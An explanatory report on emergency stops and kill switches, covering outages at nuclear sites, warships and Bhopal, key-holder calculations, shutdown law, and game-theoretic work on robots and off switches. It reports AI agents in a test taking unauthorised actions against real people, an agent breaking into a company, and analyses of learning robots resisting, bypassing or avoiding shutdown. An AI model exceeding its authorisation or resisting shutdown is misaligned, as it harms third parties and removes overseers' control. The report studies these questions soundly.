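A lost key can call for the same response as a broken sensor. According to the NRC's copy of the same *Requirements*, a plant must take compensatory measures as soon as it discovers or suspects that someone may have compromised a key, code or password, and keep them in place until it has corrected the problem. The control room may show no fault at a gate even when an unauthorised person has its code.

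People can substitute well for some equipment. A guard with a radio beside a failed fence sensor can notice an intruder and also judge what caused a disturbance, which the sensor could not do. A guard can also check badges at a door with a broken card reader. For movable vehicle barriers, the rule requires a second power source or a way to work them by hand, so that staff can still close them if the power fails. Such a backup is especially valuable because it is already at the gate when that happens.

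Finding enough guards is a problem when a lot of equipment stops at once. One guard can watch a section of fence where the sensors have failed. But if the example site's fence has thirty sections and an emergency shutdown turns off the sensors in all of them, the site needs thirty guards immediately, and ninety a day if they work eight-hour shifts. It can't simply take them from the response force. Under 10 CFR 73.55, a nuclear plant must always have at least ten armed responders inside its protected area, and may not give them other duties that could interfere with their response. Posting these responders along the fence to restore detection might weaken the plant's response.

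Guards cannot intercept a missile, and they can only partly replace a weapon that reacts in a second or two. The emergency may also make it impossible to post them, for example when toxic gas is drifting across the fence. Under the rule, a plant may, with a licensed reactor operator's approval, suspend security measures in an emergency where no adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent, or in severe weather to protect the security staff. It must reinstate the measures as soon as conditions permit.

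A substitute that is only partly effective can still reduce the risk a great deal. Let q be the share of attacks that succeed while it is in place, so that q replaces the 100% assumed earlier. The total becomes

aq + (1 − a)(p(1 − f) + qf)

If extra guards stop four out of five attacks during the off period, q is 20%. With the defences off for 24 hours and 10% of attackers waiting, the share that succeeds falls from about 11% to 2.9%. The 20% is invented, and it applies only once the guards are in position. If they take fifteen minutes to get there, an attacker who caused the shutdown has that long to act before they arrive.

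Extra guards can also reveal the outage, because anyone watching a fence that normally has no guards will wonder why ten have appeared. A site could post guards on random days when nothing is wrong, so that their presence reveals less, but this is expensive and few sites would do it often.

### Two warships that held their fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 of the crew died. The ship had a Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released the findings of fact from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation but blacked out the opinions. Sharp found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack.

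Standby meant that somebody had to give one more command to bring the gun into action. The man who operated it had gone to the toilet about nineteen minutes before the first missile hit. A senior technician had let him go, but nobody told the officer in charge of the ship's defence. The fighter turned towards the ship four minutes before the impact, and no one in the control room noticed. Two minutes later, the fighter fired its first missile. When the officer in charge saw that the aircraft had changed course, the crew had about two minutes left to recognise an attack, fill the empty weapons post and bring a gun into action, but they never fired a shot.

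The ship's captain told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. (Sharp found that the gun was in standby, not manual.) The captain's fear was reasonable, since Iraq was close to being an ally and its aircraft flew over American ships every day. The U.S. Naval Institute, an association for naval professionals, counts 330 Iraqi missions of this type in the preceding nine months. But those missions had also struck 40 ships, and the Stark's officers had been warned in a briefing about indiscriminate attacks.

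Other protection was missing too. The captain believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his watch officers did. The maintenance schedule called for test-firing the gun every month to calibrate it, but the crew had last done so in March because they wrongly thought they could do it only in approved gunnery areas. The Naval Institute adds that the operator of the system that detects enemy radar had silenced its missile alarm, which he said went off too easily and distracted him.

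It is uncertain whether the gun would have saved the ship. The Naval Institute thinks it might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. But the Institute finds no sign that the gun detected the missiles, even though the gun searches for targets on standby, and says they may have come in along the edge of its blind zone. Unlike Sharp, the Institute says the gun was switched off until about a minute before the impact, though it could not fire whether it was off or on standby.

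On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah hit the Hanit, an Israeli missile ship off Beirut, with a missile from the shore and killed four sailors. The Navy's first explanation resembled the Stark captain's. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the ship could intercept missiles and aircraft automatically, but the Navy had not turned the system on because so many Israeli aircraft were in the area. Navy sources said they would have turned it on if they had known that Hezbollah had such missiles.

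The final inquiry, that November, found that an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, as Greenberg reported in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* quotes a trade newspaper's version, in which the officer put them on standby. The crew had also kept a fault in one of the main radars from the captain. The navy's commander attributed the officer's decision to the general belief that there was no missile threat. On the morning of the attack, another officer had warned that there might be one, but senior officers dismissed the warning.

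An outage should be kept secret from attackers, but not from the person in command. The captain of the Hanit didn't know that his ship's defences were off, so he could not arrange a substitute, move the ship further out or order them back on. Katz reports in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* that the officer who switched them off was later reprimanded but stayed in the service.

People disagreed about whether the defences would have helped. The Jerusalem Post reported that the inquiry panel thought the crew should have thwarted the attack. The navy's commander replied that two other ships had picked up the missile and mistaken it for an Israeli aircraft, so the Hanit would have been hit anyway. His argument is stronger for a system that waits for human approval than for one in automatic mode, which would not have needed the crew to recognise the missile. But an automatic system that could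 not tell the missile from a friendly aircraft might also have fired at friendly aircraft.

Kessner (2006) reports in *Committee* that, according to industry and defence sources, any one of the ship's four layers of defence could have beaten the missile if that layer had been on and working properly. Some of these sources may have had an interest in saying so, because foreign navies had bought the same interception system and were watching. Another source thought it understandable that the captain had not kept everything in full automatic. The small, mostly junior crew could not stay at full alert for days without sleep. The navy had also generally assumed that the danger from the shore ended about six kilometres out, but reports put the ship about 14 kilometres out when the missile struck.

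Both crews had held their ship's defences back as a precaution against hitting friendly aircraft, not as an emergency shutdown, and an arrangement like this can last for weeks. If a defence is off for half the year, f is 50% in the formula for random attacks, and slightly more than half of all attacks succeed. The crews were relying almost entirely on the belief that nobody would attack.

### Bhopal

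A plant can also suffer a disaster while its defences are off even if no enemy is waiting for that moment. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. How it got there remains disputed, and the company has blamed sabotage. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city and killed thousands of people.

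Investigators later established why several systems had failed to slow the reaction or deal with the gas. Some months earlier, the plant's managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration, apparently to save money. The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby because the plant was not producing the chemical at the time. The flare tower, which would have burned gas off, was out of service because workers had removed a corroded section of its pipe. Even in working order, the scrubber and flare were probably too small for such a large release, but the chemical would have reacted more slowly in a cold tank, giving the staff more time.

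Each of these outages had an ordinary explanation, but together they were disastrous. If three safeguards are each off 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are off together 0.1% of the time. At Bhopal the reasons were related. The plant was losing money and had stopped making the chemical, so its managers had less reason to run or repair the equipment, although the tank was still full. Managers of a guarded site can make the same mistake by scheduling all its maintenance for a quiet week. Before switching anything off, someone needs to check what else is already off.

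### Defences that an enemy disables

The owners had turned off or neglected the defences on both ships and at Bhopal, but on 7 October 2023 attackers disabled defences on Israel's barrier around Gaza. The barrier had cameras, sensors and guns that soldiers fired remotely from control rooms, so the guns were human-approved weapons, not fully automatic ones. At the start of its assault, Hamas attacked the guns, the cameras and the communications that linked them to their operators. Many of the soldiers in the control rooms could no longer see what was happening at the fence or shoot. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military concluded in its own inquiries, released in 2025, that it had relied too heavily on the barrier and had misjudged what Hamas intended to do.

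A case like this gives little reason to remove or keep a kill switch, because no defender used one. The attacker chooses when the off period begins, so keeping the outage secret or planning a short one would not help. An alarm when equipment goes silent would help, along with enough people nearby who can respond without the equipment. The timely-detection rule still applies to these responders, and on 7 October far too few soldiers were near the fence for the number of attackers.

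The danger of a typical off period can't be worked out from these disasters, because they are famous for ending badly. Off periods that pass without an attack or accident don't get public inquiries. Yadav's figure of more than 2,000 hours a year of degraded or inoperable security equipment at one nuclear facility suggests that such uneventful periods are extremely common. The cases can show how defences come to be off and what people overlook at the time, but estimating how often this leads to harm would require a count of all off periods, including the uneventful ones.

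### A test with the safeguards off

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, does provide such a count. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a computer-security challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the open internet and switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block dangerous behaviour, in order to measure the most that the models could do.

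AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 actions in all. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 8% is not a general failure rate for AI systems without safeguards. One agent's sustained activity produced most of the actions, and some later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent. In a number of runs, faulty task instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The agents clearly needed the internet connection to reach outsiders, but AISI reports no matching runs with the filters on, so this test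 cannot show how much difference the filters would have made.

AISI responded quickly once it knew about the behaviour, but it found out late. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff had stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and in the most serious case an outside volunteer checking a proposed change to some public software rejected it.

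A nuclear plant that took such filters out of service would have had to replace them with equivalent protection. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but it had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation. It is now adding that monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

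## Who may order the shutdown, and how is a false order refused?

If an intruder could press the weapon's stop button at the example site, or trick an officer into pressing it, the intruder could choose when the off period begins. Allowing fewer people to press the button reduces this risk, but someone in danger may then have to wait longer for one of them.

### Anyone present, or only named people

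Anyone may stop an escalator, because there may be no time to find a supervisor, and the law deals with misuse afterwards. Perez notes that London's railway byelaws impose a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause". But when everyone present could have pressed the button, the authorities may never find out whom to fine.

An open rule also relies on people remembering the button. After the man caught in the escalator near Boston died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use it. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents are too few to be sure.

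At a guarded site, misuse does more harm than bruising a few riders. If 200 staff, contractors and visitors can reach a button that switches off the defences, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. This excludes intruders, for whom a public button may be the quickest way in.

Restricting the button to named people avoids most false orders, but the person who sees the danger, such as a contractor standing in front of the weapon, may not be one of them. A site also cannot count on trained people to stop in time. Perez cites research on pilots whose approach to a runway is unstable, for example because they are too fast or too high. The rules require them to abandon the landing, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

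After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a rule that requires oil refinery employers to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. Federal law gives an employee who sees the hazard only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could cause death or serious injury.

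The refinery rule would suit the weapon at the example site. Anyone in the yard could call for a stop from an emergency phone, and the officer watching the weapon would decide. This step delays the stop by a few seconds, so if the caller might be in the line of fire, the officer should stop the weapon before questioning the call.

A patrol robot needs a stop button on its body that anyone can press, because the robot might pin someone against a wall with no officer nearby. An intruder could press it too, but only by walking up to the robot in view of its cameras, and the press can raise an alarm in the control room. The site then loses one robot for a few minutes, and the officers learn where the intruder is. A remote command that stops every robot at once would be far more useful to an intruder, so only the officers should be able to send it.

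### How many keys?

The example site has five officers with keys. We assume that each has a 0.9 probability of being reachable in an emergency, and a 0.02 probability of either being wrongly willing to stop the defences or having lost control of a key to someone who is. We also assume that what happens to one officer does not affect the others.

If a stop needs k keys, the chance that enough officers are reachable is the sum, for every i from k to 5, of

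C(5, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(5 − i)

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i officers from five. With two keys, for instance, a stop is unavailable if nobody is reachable (0.001%) or if exactly one officer is (0.045%), which leaves 99.95%. The chance of a wrongful stop comes from the same formula, with 0.02 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Keys needed | A stop is available | A wrongful stop is possible |
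|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 91.9% | Under 0.0001% |
| 5 | 59.0% | Under 0.0001% |

Adding a second key seems worthwhile because it makes a wrongful stop 25 times less likely and reduces availability by less than 0.05 percentage points. A third key would make a wrongful stop another 50 times less likely, but the officers would then be unable to order a genuine stop in about one emergency in 117, compared with one in 2,200 with two keys.

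These figures depend heavily on how much time the officers have. A probability of 0.9 may be fair if they have several minutes to answer a call. If the weapon is about to fire, they may have only about ten seconds to act. If each officer has only an even chance of acting in that time, a stop is available 97% of the time if it takes one key, 81% if it takes two and 50% if it takes three.

Suppose real emergencies are as common as attempts by an outsider to find a corrupt officer. By a rough estimate, if officers have several minutes to respond, requiring a second key is worthwhile unless a missed stop does more than about 200 times as much harm as a wrongful one. If they have ten seconds, it is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a missed one. Failing to stop the weapon could kill a contractor, while a needless stop leaves the gates locked and the guards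 on duty, so stopping the weapon should require only one key.

### What the five officers have in common

The calculation treats the officers as independent, but real officers are not, because they share a building, a radio network and an employer.

Suppose the emergency also has a 1% chance of cutting off all five keyholders together, perhaps because smoke fills the control room or the radios fail. A stop is then available about 99.0% of the time if one key is required and 98.95% if two are. The shared cause now accounts for almost every missed stop. A second stop button in another building, with its own wiring, would therefore help a good deal, but giving keys to more people in the same building would hardly help.

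Dishonesty and deception can also affect several officers at once. They may all obey the same corrupt manager, keep their passwords in a single file that is stolen, or believe the same plausible caller. If there is a 1% chance that all the officers are compromised together, the risk of a wrongful stop is about 1.4% with two keys and 1.0% with three. The third key then adds little, although it cut the risk fiftyfold when the officers were independent.

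The two-key rule most commonly fails because officers trust each other. If a colleague asks for the second key at three in the morning, an officer will probably provide it without checking the story. If every officer does this, one corrupt officer can get the defences switched off despite the rule, and the risk goes back to 9.6%. Choosing the two officers from different departments should make this less likely, since they have different managers and less reason to do each other favours.

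A site can also have people watch each other instead of approving each other's commands. According to 10 CFR 73.55, the US nuclear security rule, a plant facing a credible threat must apply a two-person rule in its vital areas. Nobody may be there alone, and each person must stay in the other's sight.

### Stopping and re-arming

One key should be enough to stop the weapon. Re-arming should take two or three, because it lets the weapon kill again and there is usually time to find the extra officers. With three keys, a wrongful re-arming is possible only 0.008% of the time, assuming the keys are independent, but the weapon stays off longer whenever the third officer is hard to find.

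This arrangement lets a single corrupt officer stop the weapon, then stop it again every time the others re-arm it. The others therefore need a way to suspend that officer's key. Suspending a key should require at least two other officers, because a corrupt officer who could do it alone might first disable every honest officer's key.

The vehicle gate needs the opposite arrangement. Unlocking it cuts the time an intruder needs from eight minutes to two, so the unlock command should require two keys. Locking it again could require one, provided people can still leave on foot through the pedestrian gate beside it. The number of keys should depend on what the command could do to people, rather than on whether it is labelled "stop" or "start".

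### Checking that an order is genuine

The machine also has to refuse shutdown orders from anyone who isn't on the list. Perez recounts that an AI agent studied by Shapira and colleagues obeyed a stranger's order to shut itself down.

A button on the control-room wall is protected by the room's locked door, since people normally need a badge to enter. But cleaners and visitors whom somebody let in can reach the button as easily as an officer can, so the most powerful buttons also need a key or a card.

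A remote command needs a digital signature. The officer's card holds a secret number and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the command. The machine uses a matching public number to check the signature, but that number can't be used to create one. If anyone alters the command after it is signed, the check fails. An intruder might still record a genuine command and resend it later, so each command also needs a serial number or a time, and the machine should reject any command it has already carried out. For a two-key command, the machine waits for valid signatures from two officers on the same text, and keeps both so that investigators can see who approved it.

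In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a different way to require two people. The secret code is the height at which a sloping line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each of the five officers holds one point on the line, away from that axis. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the code, but a single point is compatible with every possible crossing. (Practical versions use arithmetic with remainders, and a curve if the code should take three people.) The method suits a secret that people need only once, because after two officers have rebuilt the code, anyone who sees it can use it alone. Separate signatures are better for a command that the site may give many times.

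A valid signature proves that somebody used the card, but not that the holder was willing or that the emergency was real. If a caller claiming to be the site director asks an officer to stop the defences, the officer should ring back on a number from the site's list. Signatures also fail if an attacker has changed the program that checks them, and the malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant was built to reprogram safety controllers.

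Every check will sometimes reject a genuine order, because an officer has lost a card or a clock is wrong. The machine should always refuse a re-arming order that it can't verify. If it can't verify a shutdown order, it might be better to hold fire for thirty seconds than to refuse outright, and to sound an alarm while the control room finds out who sent the order. An intruder who sent a false order would gain thirty seconds but alert the guards. The machine would have to limit how often it holds fire this way, or the intruder could keep the weapon from firing by sending a new order every thirty seconds.

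### The American nuclear rule

US nuclear plants have an unusually specific rule on who may switch off a site's protection. Under 10 CFR 73.55(p), a suspension must be immediately needed to protect either public health and safety in an emergency or the plant's own security staff in severe weather. In both cases, there must be no immediately apparent alternative within the plant's licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

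A licensed senior operator, whom the NRC has licensed to work the reactor's controls and direct other operators, must approve the suspension before it happens. At some plants under the NRC's new framework for advanced reactors, a "generally licensed reactor operator" approves it instead. In severe weather, the security supervisor or manager must also contribute to the decision. The plant must reinstate the measures as soon as conditions permit, document the suspension, and report it to the NRC.

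The decision therefore belongs to the reactor's operators rather than its guards. This is sensible because an operator can better judge whether the reactor threatens the public. It also means that an intruder who has bribed a guard must still deceive or corrupt someone in another department. But this is a one-key rule, since one approval is enough. Paragraph (p) names no one who must approve reinstating the security measures, probably because guards and fence sensors, unlike an automatic weapon, endanger hardly anyone when reinstated.

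The rule is stricter about routine changes in a plant's two alarm stations. The operator in one station cannot change the status of a sensor, or deactivate a lock at an entrance to a protected or vital area, unless the operator in the other knows and agrees. If each operator had an independent 2% chance of being corruptible, the chance that both were would be 0.04%. But if each were independently available 90% of the time, both would be available only 81% of the time, which is too little. The rule therefore requires plants to staff both stations continuously and forbids duties that would distract the operators.

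The approval requirement would have forced closed plants with no fuel in their reactors to keep licensed senior operators available just to approve a suspension of security. In 1983, the NRC first let plants depart from their licence conditions in an emergency, and in 1986 it extended this to security measures. In 1996, it allowed certified fuel handlers to approve emergency departures at permanently closed plants, but it did not change the security rule to match. A certified fuel handler has completed NRC-approved training but has no operator's licence.

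*NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC; Duane Arnold Energy Center* (2019), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exemption for an Iowa plant that was preparing to close, lets a fuel handler approve suspensions once the plant has permanently shut down and removed the fuel from its reactor. The NRC reasoned that the conditions for a suspension and the duty to reinstate whatever was suspended would stay the same, and that fuel handlers' training covered emergencies.

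In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed changes that would leave paragraph (p) almost as it is. The same people would approve suspensions, and the operators in the two alarm stations would still have to agree. The new text does not mention fuel handlers, so closed plants would apparently still need exemptions. In severe weather, a plant could suspend "any" security measures instead of "affected" ones, as now, but the suspension would still have to be immediately needed, so this probably makes little difference.

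At present, someone with authority to direct the security staff must be on site at all times. The NRC's proposal would let plants use technology to meet this requirement another way, if they described the arrangement in their security plans and kept a technical justification for it. If the person in charge gives orders from off site, the guards will depend much more on being able to check that those orders are genuine. The proposal would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out its own number.

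The proposal would delete a good example of different rules for switching defences off and back on. At plants that use certain fuel containing plutonium, the present rule requires two managers, one from security and one from operations, to approve removing the locks from the machinery that moves the fuel. An armed officer must be present before the locks come off and stay until the power is off and the locks are back on. The rule doesn't require two managers to approve putting the locks back. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the provisions for this fuel have never applied to any plant.

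### Weapons and the European "stop" button

Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The controls must also give operators feedback on the system's status, because a crew that misunderstands standby can make a fatal mistake. The directive does not specify how many people either command requires.

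The directive requires senior officials to give most autonomous weapons a special review before development and again before use. It exempts a weapon that operators supervise and that defends a staffed installation against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if the weapon targets objects such as missiles. The example site's weapon may fire at people, so it would not qualify. The directive would not bind a private site in any case.

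Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but a patrol robot at a civilian site could fall under it, depending on what it does.

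Perez points out that the Act requires the company supplying the system to build in a way to stop it, but does not specify who may order a stop or on what evidence. The organisation using the system must suspend it when there is reason to think the system presents a risk, but the Act does not specify who may decide to restart it. Perez also doubts that a human overseer is a reliable safeguard, because people become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs them. This applies to an officer who has watched a weapon do nothing for eight months.

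### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, outside officials' power to stop a dangerous operation varies from law to law. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order instead. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, for at most sixty days, if going to court is not feasible.

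Perez finds no American law written for AI that lets anyone order a running system to halt. In June 2026, the government restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models through an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department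 and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the system must also have earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A manufacturer of patrol robots is very unlikely to meet those tests. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that nobody offers to outsiders.

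On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, supports requiring a kill switch and hopes for bipartisan AI legislation before then, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on a separate kill-switch bill that Kennedy was about to introduce.

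If the department gets this power, it will give the order and the company will have to carry it out. Like an officer at the example site, an engineer who receives a shutdown order at night will need some way to check that it is genuine.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied what happens in practice. He took about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and analysed 1,213 of them. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each incident, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the incidents analysed, or about 970, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

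Perez examined what was missing in incidents where a stop had been possible but did not happen. When the harm was informational, economic or social, as with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority. Somebody could intervene in practice, but nobody clearly had the right to. When the harm was physical, as with vehicles and robots, or when the system was an agent acting by itself, it was mostly the technical means. Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems.

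The 80% is probably too high for AI systems in general, because a harmful system that somebody stops early may never do enough damage to reach a public database. The two language models may also make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person who had investigated the incident.

The pattern in the physical cases is still a warning for a site that buys patrol robots. Its managers might spend months deciding who may order a shutdown, then find that the robots have no reliable way to carry it out.

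## Will robots that learn accept being stopped and restarted?

A patrol robot that learns might gain something by staying on, unlike a gate lock. Engineers often train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that score highest. Suppose the example site gives each patrol robot one point for every hour it watches the fence. A robot that is switched off for a day misses out on 24 points. If it finds a way to stay on and the scoring doesn't penalise this, training will reinforce that behaviour.

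A robot can resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't do its task while it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A guard robot's reason for resisting is also close to its owners' concern, since the site is less well guarded while the robot is off.

To resist being stopped, the robot must also be able to do something about its switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't prevent them from doing so, so its goals make no difference to whether it stops. A patrol robot that learns only how to steer around puddles is in much the same position. But if a robot can predict what the officers will do, and can affect them or the switch, its goals could make a difference to whether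 it stops.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose a patrol robot at the example site sees someone by the fence and could pin them there. Pinning them is worth +10 if they are an intruder and −20 if not, and switching off is worth 0. The robot puts the probability of an intruder at 0.6, so acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.

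An officer who never made mistakes would let the robot pin only intruders, which makes deferring worth 6. If the officer makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 20 = 6 − 14e

The robot therefore defers if e is below about 0.43. Above that, it switches itself off, because that is worth 0 and both alternatives are worth less. The table shows the same calculation for more confident robots.

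| Probability of an intruder | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Defers if e is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 | Acts alone |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 | Acts alone |

A confident robot expects the officer to catch few mistakes, but it still loses out whenever the officer wrongly stops it. If it is completely certain, it defers only to someone who never makes mistakes. This can be reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

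The danger is that overconfidence can lead the robot both to make a mistake and to act without asking the officer, who might have corrected it. Suppose the officer errs 20% of the time, and the robot puts the probability of an intruder at 0.9 when it should be 0.6. The robot calculates that acting alone is worth 7 and deferring to the officer is worth 6.8, so it doesn't ask. At the correct probability, acting alone is worth −2 and deferring is worth 3.2.

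In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the person's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. Suppose a cautious officer never lets the robot pin an innocent person, but also calls it off a quarter of the time when the target is an intruder. If the probability that the target is an intruder is 0.9, deferring is worth 6.75 and acting alone is worth 7, so the robot bypasses the officer, even though the officer would have prevented every injury to an innocent person.

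Setting the value of switching off to 0 also leaves out any loss while the robot is off. If each shutdown has a value of −5 because a stretch of fence then goes unwatched, the robot at 0.9 defers only if e is below 0.10, instead of 0.18. When the robot at 0.6 distrusts the officer, it now acts alone instead of switching itself off, because acting has a value of −2.

### How far the game applies to real robots

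The game assumes a robot that tries to serve the person and treats the off switch as information about what they want. The robot that earns a point an hour does neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that takes its reward for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that a robot with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people would want to keep its switch, but points out that the result weakens if the robot is overconfident or the person is irrational. Most of the difficulty is in building a robot that reliably meets these conditions.

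However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty produces less value, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. A guard robot that asked the officers about every fox would soon exhaust them, and they would then make more mistakes.

The game also consists of a single decision, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A real robot might do better by disabling the switch, driving closer to read the person's badge, and then deciding. The game does not penalise waiting either, although an intruder can get through an unlocked gate at the example site in two minutes. The game explains why confidence and obedience conflict, but a site could not use it to show that a particular robot will stop.

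### What a robot learns from being stopped

Repeated stops can change what a robot learns, even if it never touches its switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is now 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in.

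A patrol robot that officers often stop near the staff car park could learn in the same way to avoid that part of the fence. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted patrols from its training data is likely to introduce another bias, so this is not a reliable fix.

Their solution treats a stop as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. A robot is safely interruptible if its own choices get ever closer to those that would be best if it were never interrupted again. This must hold whatever triggers the stops and whatever the robot has to do during them.

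Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Both keep a table of estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After each step, they update the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ sets how much it values later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the robot did something else, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot actually took, which the override may have forced on it.

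If we ignore the discount for later rewards, Q-learning in the warehouse example assigns a value of 1 to being outside, because carrying a box is still the best action there. Sarsa includes the forced stops in its average, so it assigns being outside a value of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Q-learning therefore meets the definition and ordinary Sarsa does not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with an action the robot would have chosen itself.

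The proof holds only if the robot sometimes ignores the stop button while it is learning, though less and less often. Otherwise, if people always interrupt the robot in the same place, it may never learn what it could have achieved there. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the robot could still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. Designers can choose a much smaller fraction, but no fraction above zero is acceptable for an emergency stop, because the robot might be crushing someone.

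A site can avoid this by training the robot and freezing what it has learned before putting it on patrol. The robot then can't learn anything from being stopped, but it can't adapt when someone moves a fence. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so they don't cover mistakes that nobody can undo. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether engineers can easily modify other kinds of learning, such as policy search, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly.

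After a restart, a safely interruptible robot should go back to patrolling the car park as if nobody would stop it again. The site's operators want this after an emergency, but not before a planned shutdown. If maintenance staff switch the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish its round and park out of the way first. Orseau and Armstrong think planned shutdowns may need a completely different solution.

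### The shutdown problem

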